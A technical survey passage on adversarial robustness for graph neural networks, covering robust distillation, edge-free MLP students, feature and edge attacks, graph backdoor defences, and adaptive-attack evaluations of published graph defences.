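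### When a robust teacher doesn't help

A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Goldblum and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet, about four times as large as ResNet18, to 84.4% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. A student distilled from it on clean images had a higher clean accuracy of 92.5%, but a robust accuracy of only 5.5%.

Mixing in the true labels can have the same effect. With the adversarially trained ResNet18 as teacher and no true labels, the student's robust accuracy was 38.2%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.99, which gives the true labels a weight of 1%, lowered it to 28.4%. At $\alpha = 0.95$, robust accuracy fell to 9.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6%. All these students trained on clean images, where the easiest way to match the true labels is to use whatever patterns work without an attacker.

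Attacked inputs reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces some failures to training examples that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these examples, the student memorises noise to match it, which eventually harms the student's robustness on new inputs. An uncertain teacher puts less pressure on the student to memorise noise. Lee and Chung therefore suggest choosing a teacher by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, on these examples. For example, a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, while the less certain (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has 0.90.

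*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also links failures to the teacher's confidence, but it measures the share of attacks built against the student that also fool the teacher. On CIFAR-10, students became more robust when this share was higher. Both measures take little compute and can be calculated before a long training run, although neither paper tested them on graphs.

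### What a graph version needs

ARD can be adapted to node classification by replacing the attacked image with an attacked graph:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{\alpha\tau^2}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} D_{KL}\Big(p_{T,i}^{\tau}(A,X)\,\Big\|\,p_{S,i}^{\tau}(\tilde{A},X)\Big) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{i \in V_L}\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,\, p_{S,i}(A,X)\big)$$

$V$ is the set of all training nodes and $V_L$ is the subset with labels. $A$ is the clean graph and $\tilde{A}$ is the graph, among those within the budget, on which the current student does worst. The teacher runs on $A$, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions while running on $\tilde{A}$.

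PGD on edges can generate $\tilde{A}$ for a small graph, and PR-BCD can do so for a larger one. The attack also requires class labels. For unlabelled nodes, the teacher's predicted class can be used as the label.

A single attacked graph exposes the student to few altered neighbourhoods. A budget of 5% on Cora is about 271 edges, which can touch at most 542 of the 2,708 nodes. The other 80% keep their original neighbours, and many would be almost unaffected. Attacking different nodes at each training step would spread the changes more evenly. Limiting the changes at each node would also stop the attack from using its whole budget on a few nodes.

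#### When the attack changes the right answer

A small change to an image's pixels rarely changes what the image shows, but a few new edges can change a node's true class. In the earlier example, a paper with two citations gains four from another field. ARD would train the student to keep the teacher's original prediction for that paper, even though its topic may have changed.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* calls this over-robustness. A deployer can reduce the problem by allowing fewer changes at nodes with few edges, and by leaving nodes with only one or two edges out of the attack. Another option is to run the teacher on the attacked graph as well, so that its soft label can shift when the evidence does. Maroto and colleagues do this with images and mix the result with the true label:

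$$\text{target} = \alpha\,f_T(x') + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

Here $f_T(x')$ is the teacher's prediction for the attacked input. Goldblum and colleagues found that using this prediction in ARD lowered both clean and robust accuracy. On graphs, using it makes sense only if the teacher is robust, because otherwise the student would learn the wrong class caused by the attack.

The choice also matters if the teacher gets its robustness from purification. Lee and Park's purifier did not change the GCN's clean accuracy on Cora. If it also leaves most individual predictions unchanged, the soft labels from the clean graph will be nearly the same with and without it. The student can then benefit from the purifier only if the teacher also uses it to label attacked graphs.

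A deployer can check for over-robustness by taking held-out nodes with weak features and replacing all their neighbours with nodes from another class. If the student's predictions almost never change, it has probably stopped using the edges.

### What GNN studies have tested

No published work appears to apply ARD from one GNN to another and report both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under an evasion attack. The closest work uses a different kind of teacher, defends against a different kind of attack, or uses "robust" or "adversarial" in a different sense.

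#### Attacks on the graph's edges

*PROSPECT* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains two models at the same time and distils each into the other. One is GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines a node's own vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only the node's features. Each model has its own version of the distillation loss, which uses the other model's current prediction as the soft label.

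The two models make different mistakes. The table gives accuracy on Cora and on UAI, a graph with low homophily, before and after Metattack poisoned the training graph. The last row is the share of nodes that at least one model classified correctly.

| Model, trained separately | Cora, clean | Cora, poisoned | UAI, clean | UAI, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 83.5 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
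| At least one correct | 88.7 | 82.8 | 70.1 | 66.9 |

On the poisoned Cora graph, the MLP was right on about 11% of nodes that GraphSAGE got wrong. This is the most GraphSAGE could gain by taking the MLP's answer whenever it was better, not the measured gain from distillation. The MLP can help as a teacher even though it is less accurate, because the attack didn't change the data it uses.

Deng and colleagues report better robustness and clean accuracy than existing defences on five homophilic and three heterophilic graphs. They describe PROSPECT as completely immune to changed edges at prediction time, but that argument applies only to the MLP, which doesn't use edges. The GNN student still combines its neighbours' features, so an attacker can affect its predictions by adding a neighbour. Learning from the MLP may make the GNN rely less on edges, but its robustness to evasion has to be measured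 separately.

#### Backdoors

Self-distillation uses one part of a model as the teacher for another, instead of a separate teacher model. *On Self-Distilling Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced it to GNNs to improve their accuracy. *Defending Graph Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks via Symmetry-Aware Graph Self-Distillation* (2025) adapts it to remove backdoors from graph classifiers.

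That method, GSD-BD, uses the margin between the largest logit and the next largest. A trigger usually has to overcome the evidence for the true class, which tends to produce an unusually large margin in the deeper layers. GSD-BD fits a distribution to the margins of a few clean graphs and marks a graph as suspicious if its margin is very unlikely under that distribution. It then fine-tunes the model to bring each suspicious graph's margins in deeper layers closer to its margins in earlier layers. If a graph's margin is 3 in one layer and 9 in the next, the penalty is (9 − 3)² = 36. A cross-entropy term on the remaining graphs protects accuracy on clean graphs.

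The paper argues that if the model classifies every clean graph with a margin of at least $m$, a trigger must shift the logits by at least $2m$. The derivation assumes that a triggered graph's logits are the sum of the clean graph's logits and the trigger's. Because a GNN has nonlinear layers, its logits don't generally add this way, so the result is better read as an intuition than as a guarantee.

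GSD-BD was robust to three backdoor attacks on four datasets, according to the paper. An evasion attack doesn't need an association planted during training and can stop as soon as the wrong class is slightly ahead, so its margin may be small, in which case fine-tuning against large margins wouldn't help.

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) also uses distillation to remove backdoors when clean data is limited. It matches the intermediate layers of the teacher and student, and argues that earlier graph distillation methods couldn't capture good enough representations from those layers.

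#### Random noise and other meanings of "robust"

*On Representation Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trained small GNNs to preserve the relationships between a larger teacher's node representations. On sparse or noisy 3D scans, these students were more robust than students from two other distillation methods, and sometimes more robust than their teachers. This result is useful for unreliable sensors, but it gives little evidence of robustness to adversarial edges because the test didn't include attacks.

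In *DuoKD*, Huo, Huang and colleagues (2026) distil knowledge from a large language model into a GNN and filter out the language model's low-confidence answers. They describe the result as "robust representation learning", a broader and vaguer claim than robust accuracy under a stated attack and budget.

The word "adversarial" is no more reliable. In *Online Adversarial Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) use it for a training technique in which one network is trained to identify which of two GNNs produced a representation. The technique is meant to improve accuracy and involves no attacker. The "adversarial self-knowledge distillation process" in Peng and Xu's *Surrogate as Teacher* (2026) is a poisoning attack that changes the graph to make a student's predictions differ as much as possible from its teacher's.

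### Choosing the teacher, temperature, graphs and student

Direct evidence is so limited that distilling a robust GNN for deployment is still an experiment. The image results can suggest where to start, and the natural baseline is an adversarially trained GNN without a teacher. The teacher is useful only if distillation beats that baseline on clean or robust accuracy.

#### Teacher

The deployed GNN is the obvious first teacher, because it already exists and its soft labels should help preserve clean accuracy. It should be compared with an adversarially trained teacher. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* suggests two other architectures. Transfer attacks were least effective against GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP, which makes predictions from node features and then spreads them through the graph. A direct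 attack on either model could still do much more damage than a transferred one.

Several teachers that take little compute to train may work as well as one that takes much more. Maroto and colleagues averaged the outputs of four image models trained with a fast form of adversarial training, which together took about as much compute as one model trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, the student of the four had 84.1% clean and 47.5% robust accuracy, compared with 82.7% and 47.7% for the student of the single model. They also found that combining ordinary and robust teachers gives more control over the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. However, *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that a teacher less accurate than the student can reduce the student's clean accuracy.

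Trying teachers from different stages of training also helps. In Maroto and colleagues' experiments, stopping the teacher's training early made the student more robust but lowered its clean accuracy. The best stopping point depended on the network and the dataset.

#### Temperature

The exact temperature seems to matter little once it is well above 1. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust teacher on clean images, the student's robust accuracy was 35.4% at temperature 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at temperatures from 10 to 100. A deployer could try 1, 3 and 10 and keep the best.

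Robustness tests should attack the student's logits, because training at a high temperature can make the gradients of its output probabilities too small for an attack to use. If robust accuracy rises with temperature under an attack on the probabilities but not under one on the logits, the improvement is only gradient masking.

#### Distillation graphs

A student can learn more of the teacher's behaviour from more varied inputs. In a clean-distillation experiment on images, flipping and cropping raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%. Adding adversarial images built against the teacher raised it only to 38.3%. For graphs, earlier snapshots and copies with edges removed at random could provide similar variety, although nobody seems to have measured how they affect robustness to edges chosen by an attacker.

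The soft labels can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues point out that a social network gains millions of links a day, so a teacher trained on an old graph may produce poor labels for the current one. The deployer should refresh the soft labels on a recent graph, but only after checking that graph for attacks. Otherwise, the student may learn the predictions the attacker wants.

Generating attacked graphs takes most of the training time. On one graphics card, clean distillation of MobileNetV2, an image classifier, took 5.1 hours, while ARD took 41.1. A faster version of ARD, which updates the attack and the student's weights together, took 5.2 hours, but its robust accuracy was 37.1% instead of 50.4%. Cutting the attack steps from ten to four also saved time and lowered robust accuracy only to 46.5%, with slightly better clean accuracy.

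#### Student size

The student can be the same size as its teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to distil ResNet18 into another ResNet18, robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 51.2%, slightly more than the smaller MobileNetV2 reached. A deployer who cares only about robustness can therefore start with the current architecture.

Removing a layer usually speeds up prediction more than making every layer narrower. Deng and colleagues note that the computation needed for one prediction grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each node has ten neighbours, a three-layer GNN may need information from about 1,000 nodes, and a two-layer one from about 100. *Adversarial Curriculum Graph-Free Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reduces both the number of layers and their width. It pairs teachers labelled 5-64 with students labelled 3-32, where the first number appears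 to be the layer count and the second the width.

A shallower student also limits where an attacker can act. Changes three steps away from a target node can affect a three-layer GNN's prediction for that node, but not a two-layer GNN's. Reducing the depth doesn't protect against edges added at the target itself, and the student loses any genuine information from nodes three steps away.

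## Distilling a GNN into a model that does not read edges

A student with no message-passing layers does not read edges, so an attacker cannot directly change its predictions by adding or removing them. The student is usually an MLP that takes only a node's own features as input. Researchers build such students mostly for speed. Resistance to edge attacks is a side effect, and it depends on what other inputs the student receives.

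### GLNN, the base method

*Graph-less Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard method, GLNN. It trains a GNN on the graph, records the GNN's soft label for each node, and then trains an MLP on the nodes' features with the usual distillation loss, but without a temperature. The graph affects the MLP only through the soft labels, which are used only during training.

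On Cora, an MLP trained on the true labels alone reached 59.2% accuracy, while GLNN and its teacher both reached 80.5%. But in that test GLNN had trained on the teacher's soft labels for the test nodes, so it could score well partly by memorising them.

A deployer who only needs predictions for existing nodes could store the GNN's predictions on a clean graph and look them up. Later changes to edges or features would not affect the stored predictions. A student becomes useful when new nodes arrive or features legitimately change, so its accuracy on new nodes matters most.

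### What an edge attacker can no longer do

The student's prediction for node $v$ depends only on that node's own input, $x_v$. If nothing in $x_v$ comes from the current edges, an attacker cannot alter the prediction after distillation by changing edges, injecting nodes or changing neighbours' features, no matter how many changes they make or how they choose them.

In the one-edge example, the attack switches the GNN to class B, but the student still sees 0.2 and predicts class A.

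This amounts to a certificate that holds however many edges an attacker changes, and it needs no voting. GLNN classified 73.8% of new Cora nodes correctly, and no edge attack would change that figure. With Lee and Park's purifier, a GCN classified 75.6% of new Cora nodes correctly under an adaptive attack with a 10% budget and 69.7% with a 25% budget. The experiments used different data splits, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GLNN becomes the better choice somewhere between those budgets. A stronger attack could also lower the purifier's figures.

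The condition on $x_v$ is easy to break by accident. An account's features might include its number of followers, the average amount its contacts send, or how many other accounts share its device. An attacker who adds an edge can change all three. A deployer should trace how the system computes each feature, then either remove those that depend on edges or freeze them at values from a trusted snapshot.

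The student can still be wrong, even though changes to edges don't affect it. It always gives two accounts with identical features the same prediction, even if only one belongs to a fraudster. An attacker who copies an honest user's profile can therefore get past the student without adding any edges, whereas a GNN could still have used the account's links to other fraudsters.

### Position features bring the edges back

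Many later student models lose some of this immunity in exchange for accuracy. In *NOSMOG* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the student receives the node's content features $C_v$ and position features $P_v$, which describe where the node lies in the graph. The position features come from DeepWalk, an algorithm that takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that occur close together on them. NOSMOG also trains the student to match the similarities between nodes in the teacher's representations, and to withstand small changes to content features.

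A node that arrives after training has no DeepWalk vector, so NOSMOG averages the vectors of its neighbours. That average is a round of message passing. Suppose position is a single number, 1 in the part of the graph where class A is common and −1 where class B is. A new node with two neighbours at 1 has position 1. If an attacker adds three links to nodes at −1, the position becomes

$$\frac{1 + 1 - 1 - 1 - 1}{5} = -0.2$$

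If the student relies heavily on position, its prediction may change to class B.

For older nodes, the deployer can keep the vectors from a trusted snapshot, so later edge changes have no effect. Rerunning DeepWalk on the current graph removes that protection, because a new edge changes the walks.

*Diffusion-Assisted Distillation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning with MLPs* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) proposes DAD-SGM, which uses the same inputs and the same average for new nodes but introduces a new way to train the student. The teacher is a GNN that learned node representations without class labels. Ahn and Kim add noise to these representations and train a diffusion model to predict the noise. They then train the student so that the diffusion model predicts the same noise for the student's representations as for the teacher's. At prediction time, only the student runs, and a simple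 classifier turns its representation into a class.

Other students get structural information in different ways. KMP, from *Teaching MLP More Graph Information* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), can take position features from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges. *SA-MLP* (2022) gives the student structural information explicitly, while *Edge-free but Structure-aware* (2023) uses the graph only during training. The last two papers both call their students "structure-aware", but only the student in *Edge-free but Structure-aware* is immune to edge changes at prediction time. A deployer therefore has to check which inputs a student uses when it makes predictions.

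### What the edges were worth

The most recent features-only student is G²MLP, from *Distilling Graph Geometry* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It uses the graph during training to decide what each node should learn from the teacher. The guide is Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which for an edge between $i$ and $j$ is

$$\kappa(i,j) = 1 - W_1(\mu_i, \mu_j)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the distribution of positions after a short random walk from $i$, and $W_1$ is the average number of steps needed to move one distribution onto the other. Curvature is high if the two nodes share many neighbours and low if the edge is a bridge between separate regions. At low-curvature nodes, G²MLP puts more weight on matching the teacher's outputs. At high-curvature nodes, it puts more weight on matching the teacher's internal representations.

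Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on nodes that were absent from training. Arxiv is short for OGB-arxiv.

| Dataset | GNN teacher | MLP without a teacher | GLNN | G²MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 69.1 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 75.1 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Computers | 82.8 | 67.7 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| Photo | 90.6 | 77.4 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| Cora | 81.0 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| Arxiv | 70.7 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 59.8 |

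G²MLP is immune to edge attacks and roughly equals or exceeds its teacher's scores on the first four graphs, but it scores about five points lower on Cora and 11 points lower on Arxiv.

A bigger student doesn't solve the problem on Arxiv. Zhang and colleagues made GLNN's hidden layers four times as wide, and it matched the GNN when the student had soft labels for the test nodes. On new nodes it reached about 59.7%, compared with 70.6% for the GNN. (The printed mean is 60.48%, but the differences and the combined score in the same table imply 59.70%.)

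Position features close the accuracy gap between student and teacher. With soft labels available for all nodes, G²MLP scored 64.6% on Arxiv and its teacher scored 70.7%. When Chen and colleagues added DeepWalk vectors to the student's input, its accuracy rose to 71.5%. Rumiantsev and Coates (2024), in *Graph Knowledge Distillation to Mixture of Experts*, likewise attribute the vast majority of NOSMOG's improvement to its position features. The gain of about seven points on Arxiv is therefore a fair estimate of the accuracy a deployer gives up by keeping edges out of the input.

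The loss of accuracy on other graphs is less certain, because published results disagree. FF-G2M, another features-only student, scored 72.0% on new Cora nodes in Chen and colleagues' experiments, nine points below its teacher. In Ahn and Kim's experiments, it averaged 80.5% over five teachers, less than one point below the teachers' average. Ahn and Kim used self-supervised teachers, which may explain some of the difference.

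Students that gain immunity by not reading edges don't always lose accuracy on graphs with low homophily. Ahn and Kim tested three graphs with homophily rates between 0.06 and 0.22. With one teacher, GLNN lost no accuracy on any of them. With another, it scored 67.6% on Wisconsin, a network of 251 web pages, compared with the teacher's 80.4%. NOSMOG and DAD-SGM both matched that teacher. The loss seems to depend on whether the teacher had learned something from the edges that the features don't contain. These graphs are also tiny. Most scores on Texas, the smallest, differ by multiples of about 2.7 points, which suggests that a single test node changes the score by that much.

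### Attacks that happen before distillation

The student is immune only to edge changes made after the teacher produced its soft labels. If the attacker adds the edge to the −1.5 node before then, the GNN's soft label for the target favours class B, and the student learns to predict B for a node with feature 0.2. Deleting the edge afterwards doesn't correct the student, and other nodes with similar features may get the wrong class too.

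A teacher trained on a clean graph and then run on an attacked one is likely to give wrong soft labels mainly near the attack. The weight-swapping experiment with Metattack showed that a teacher trained on a poisoned graph can be wrong almost anywhere. A student that copied this teacher would learn many of its errors.

True labels can correct some of this, but only for labelled nodes and only if the loss includes the labels. Chen and colleagues gave the labels zero weight in the node-classification experiments. G²MLP may also amplify an earlier attack, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. An adversarial edge usually joins separate regions, so it tends to have low curvature, and the method then puts more weight on copying the teacher's outputs at the attacked nodes.

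*Quantifying the Knowledge in GNNs for Reliable Distillation into MLPs* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the student extra supervision from nodes where the teacher's uncertainty changes little under noise. A deployer could adapt this by deleting random edges and giving less weight to soft labels that change easily. That might reduce the influence of attacked nodes, but it is untested and wouldn't help if the teacher is consistently wrong.

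Regular retraining gives the attacker repeated chances. With weekly retraining, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an example, an adversarial edge only has to stay in place until the next run. Before each run, the deployer can compare the new soft labels with the previous ones and review nodes whose predicted class changed although their features didn't.

### Attacks on features

An MLP can be easier to fool through a node's own features, because the neighbours' features don't help offset the change. In the toy model, the three values add up to 0.9, so an attacker has to lower the target's feature by more than 0.9 to make the GNN's score negative. Lowering it by just over 0.2 is enough for the student. If the target has nine neighbours and the ten values add up to 3.0, the attacker has to lower the feature by more than 3.0 to fool the GNN, but still by just over 0.2 to fool the student.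 However, hijacking a neighbour's account to change its features doesn't affect the student's prediction for the target.

NOSMOG addresses this weakness with adversarial training on features. In each round, PGD looks for the change $\delta$ to the content features that most increases the student's loss, with no single feature changing by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big[-\sum_{v \in V_L} y_v \log \hat{y}'_v - \sum_{v \in V} z_v \log \hat{y}'_v\Big], \qquad \hat{y}'_v = \mathrm{MLP}(C_v + \delta)$$

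Here $y_v$ is the true label, $z_v$ is the teacher's soft label and $\hat{y}'_v$ is the student's prediction for the changed features. The student learns to give the right labels despite the change. Tian and colleagues conclude that NOSMOG is robust to noisy features. But the formula leaves position features unchanged, so this training doesn't prepare the student for an attacker who changes a new node's position features by adding edges. Chen and colleagues note that NOSMOG's released configuration for Arxiv leaves out adversarial training, so a deployer should check that it is switched on.

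#### Random noise

Li and colleagues added a random matrix to the features of Pubmed. GLNN's accuracy was 76.3% without noise, 47.7% with 10% noise and 34.0% with 40%, about what guessing would achieve with three classes. KMP's accuracy was similar, at 48.9% with 10% noise and 33.2% with 40%. On Cora and Citeseer, KMP was usually about two points more accurate than GLNN. The comparison didn't include a GNN under the same noise, so it shows that these students are fragile but not that a GNN would have been safer.

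Ahn and Kim did include the teacher. They replaced each feature vector $x_v$ on Cora and Pubmed with

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_v + \alpha\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of Gaussian noise. They report that, as $\alpha$ increased, DAD-SGM outperformed GLNN, NOSMOG and the other students, and also its own teacher. They plot the accuracies without listing them.

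It is surprising that DAD-SGM beat its teacher, because a GNN averages out some of the noise. The position features may explain this, since the formula adds noise only to the node's own features and so may have left DAD-SGM with a clean description of each node's place in the graph. NOSMOG had the same advantage and did worse, so DAD-SGM's training probably helps too. But if position features account for much of the robustness, that robustness depends on an input that an edge attacker can change.

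In G²MLP's noise test, Chen and colleagues replaced up to 20% of feature entries with extreme random values and retrained every model on the damaged features at each noise level. The test therefore measures tolerance of bad data, not resistance to an attack on a finished model. On the Computers dataset, G²MLP lost 10.6 points and an MLP without a teacher lost 14.4.

#### The fast gradient sign method

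None of that noise was aimed at a particular model. Ahn and Kim also used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the loss changes with each feature and then moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x_v^* = x_v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(h_v^{\text{student}}, h_v^{\text{teacher}})\big)$$

Here $h_v$ is a representation of node $v$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the change.

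Withstanding random noise is weak evidence that a student will withstand an attack. Suppose a student computes a score by adding up 1,433 features, as many as Cora has, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If FGSM changes each feature by 0.1, all the effects have the same sign and the score changes by 1.43. If each feature changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.04.

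Ahn and Kim report that DAD-SGM was robust to FGSM, unlike the other students, but they again show this in a plot without listing accuracies. They attacked each student using that student's own loss. This is better than reusing examples built against another model, but it may have favoured DAD-SGM, whose loss compares noise predictions from the diffusion model and doesn't directly measure classification errors. Following that loss's gradient may be a poor way to change the predicted class. A fairer test would attack every student through the same classification loss, with many steps of PGD.

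FGSM also makes changes that a real attacker often can't, such as adding a tenth of a word to an abstract in Cora. A more realistic attack would add or remove a few whole words, chosen for their effect on the student.

#### Edge attacks

The robustness tests in these three papers change only features. An edge attack after distillation would leave the accuracy of GLNN or G²MLP unchanged. Testing NOSMOG and DAD-SGM against such an attack would be informative, particularly on new nodes, whose position features depend directly on current edges. Without that test, the fact that their students are MLPs is not enough reason to assume they resist edge attacks.

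### Using disagreement as an alarm

A deployer could also keep the GNN, run a features-only student beside it, and raise an alarm when their predictions differ. In the one-edge example, the predictions match on the clean graph and differ after the attack. The student adds little computation. On Arxiv, Chen and colleagues measured 8.6 milliseconds for their student and 499.7 milliseconds for its three-layer teacher.

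This use of a distilled student is best treated as an untested suggestion. The closest tested method is DETECTA's optional filter, which compares a model's predictions with and without a node's edges. A student may give a better comparison because it was trained to work without edges.

Flagging every node where the two models disagree would raise many false alarms. The models must disagree on at least as large a share of clean nodes as the difference between their accuracies, which for G²MLP and its teacher is about 5% of new nodes on Cora and 11% on Arxiv. The actual rates are probably higher because each model also makes errors that the other doesn't. A better score would be the KL divergence between the two predictions, with a threshold set using clean nodes. It would ignore cases where both models are unsure and flag those where they confidently predict different classes.

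Designers must also choose how the system responds to an alarm. If it uses the student's answer whenever the two models disagree, its output is always the student's answer, so the GNN contributes nothing. The GNN is useful only if the system keeps its answer in some disagreements, for example when the divergence is below the threshold or a reviewer chooses the GNN's answer.

An attacker can avoid the alarm by making the GNN predict the same wrong class as the student. G²MLP misclassified about 24% of new Cora nodes, and an attacker who can query the student can look for targets among them. For the rest, the attacker would need to change the target's features as well as its edges, or accept that the attack will raise the alarm.

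## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows about a defence can search for changes that get past it. A test that uses only attacks designed for an undefended model misses those changes, so the defence looks stronger than it is. Researchers working on images learned this first. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and that Athalye and colleagues soon afterwards broke seven of the nine defences they studied.

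### Seven graph defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the equivalent test on graphs. They sorted 49 published defences into categories, picked seven that cover most of the categories, and designed an adaptive attack for each. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported every result, so they could not have selected the defences that broke most easily.

| Defence | What it does | When it acts | How the attack adapts |
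|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Before prediction | Considers only edges that the rule would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version | Before prediction | Favours edges that survive the simplification |
| GNNGuard | Gives edges between dissimilar nodes less weight in every layer | During prediction | Moves the similarity cut-off so that it doesn't block gradients |
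| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | During prediction | Follows the gradients directly |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Limits the influence of unusual neighbours | During prediction | Compares each node with all others, so that every possible edge has a gradient |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph together with the model's weights | During training | Attacks several copies trained with different random seeds |
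| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features and rewards consistent predictions | Mostly during training | Fixes the randomness and starts from an attack on ProGNN |

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN edit the graph before the model runs, so a deployer can use either without changing the model. GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC also act on every prediction, but they change the model's layers, so the model normally has to be trained with those changes. None of the seven defences flags adversarial graphs or distils a student model, so the study doesn't directly test detection or distillation.

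#### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns of connection in the graph, the leading eigenvectors of its adjacency matrix, because Nettack's edges mostly affect the weaker patterns. Gradients through this simplification are very unstable, so an ordinary gradient attack performs poorly.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid those gradients by estimating how much of each new edge would survive:

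$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the eigenvectors that SVD-GCN keeps. Suppose $P_{ii}$ is 0.9 for well-connected nodes and 0.1 for ordinary ones. An edge between two well-connected nodes then keeps about 90% of its weight, while one between two ordinary nodes keeps 10%. The attack multiplies every possible change by its $W_{ij}$, which steers the search towards well-connected nodes. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

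A first working version of this attack took about three days to develop. The one against Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

#### Budgets and results

The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, with five random data splits each, and covered both evasion and poisoning. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all edges. Targeted attacks could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. Each split had 120 targets, with between one and 25 edges each. Mujkanovic and colleagues re-tuned the defences where they could, so that poor settings wouldn't make the defences look weaker than they were.

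For comparison, they built attacks against an ordinary GCN and tested each defence on the resulting graphs. They measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above an MLP's accuracy, as in the GOOD-AT comparison.

Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average. This is a relative reduction, not a loss of 40 percentage points of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their original papers reported.

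The comparison may even overstate how robust the defences are. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a better attack might do more damage. Many researchers have refined attacks on the GCN, while each defence faced an adaptive attack from only one team.

The Jaccard result is the most useful one for someone with a fixed model. Adaptive attacks on Jaccard-GCN connected nodes that shared some features, but these nodes belonged to different classes as often as the nodes connected in attacks on an ordinary GCN. The rule therefore did little to keep the attacker away from harmful edges. In a test on OGB-arXiv with a single random seed, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a similar rule based on cosine similarity helped against transferred attacks but was slightly worse than no defence under an adaptive attack.

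*GPromptShield* (2026) argues that the objection to the Jaccard rule applies to most defences, because each relies on one property that an attacker can imitate. It presents learned detectors such as GOOD-AT as a way to avoid this, but an attacker can include those in the search too, as in GOOD-AT's own tests.

### What later evaluations changed

All the strongest global evasion attacks in that study used gradients. *EvA* uses a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with many random sets of edge changes and measures the model's accuracy on each resulting graph. It then combines the most harmful sets, alters some of their edges at random, and repeats. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on defences without usable gradients.

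EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. On CoraML, accuracy fell to 53.0% when the attack could change 5% of the edges that touch test nodes. A budget of about 5% was enough to make many models, including some robust ones, less accurate than an MLP. For Soft-Median-GDC, the attack needed a budget of at least 20%, which is consistent with that model's relatively good result in the earlier study.

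The same paper also attacked randomized smoothing. The attack reduced the share of nodes with a certificate but left the smoothed model's accuracy unchanged, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes would not have revealed it. The remaining certificates were still valid. Another version of the attack made conformal prediction sets contain the true class less often than they should. This is a further reason to check how an attack affects the false alarm rate of a node detector calibrated by conformal ranking.

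Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, extended adaptive attacks to models in which every node can use information from every other node. Standard gradient attacks didn't work on these models, so their robustness was unknown. The new attacks could halve accuracy on two graph-classification datasets by injecting nodes that changed 2% of the edges. Training on these attacks substantially improved robustness, so a strong adaptive attack can also help build a defence.

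Non-adaptive testing is still common. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* covers more than 453,000 experiments but excludes attacks designed to circumvent each defence. In its tests, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilic graphs. On Cora, one edge change from Nettack fooled an undefended GCN on 29.6% of targets and GNNGuard on 6.8%. GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept an advantage in Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive tests, so the 6.8% is best read as its error rate against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

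In the benchmark, defences also helped less against evasion than against poisoning. They cut Nettack's average success rate from 53.6% to 23.6% under poisoning, but only from 49.1% to 32.2% under evasion. Published poisoning results may therefore lead people to overestimate how well a defence will protect a trained model.

### Why a detector's AUC is not enough

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Suppose every attacked node scores higher than 95% of clean nodes but lower than the other 5%. The AUC is 0.95, yet any threshold with a false alarm rate below 5% catches none of the attacked nodes.

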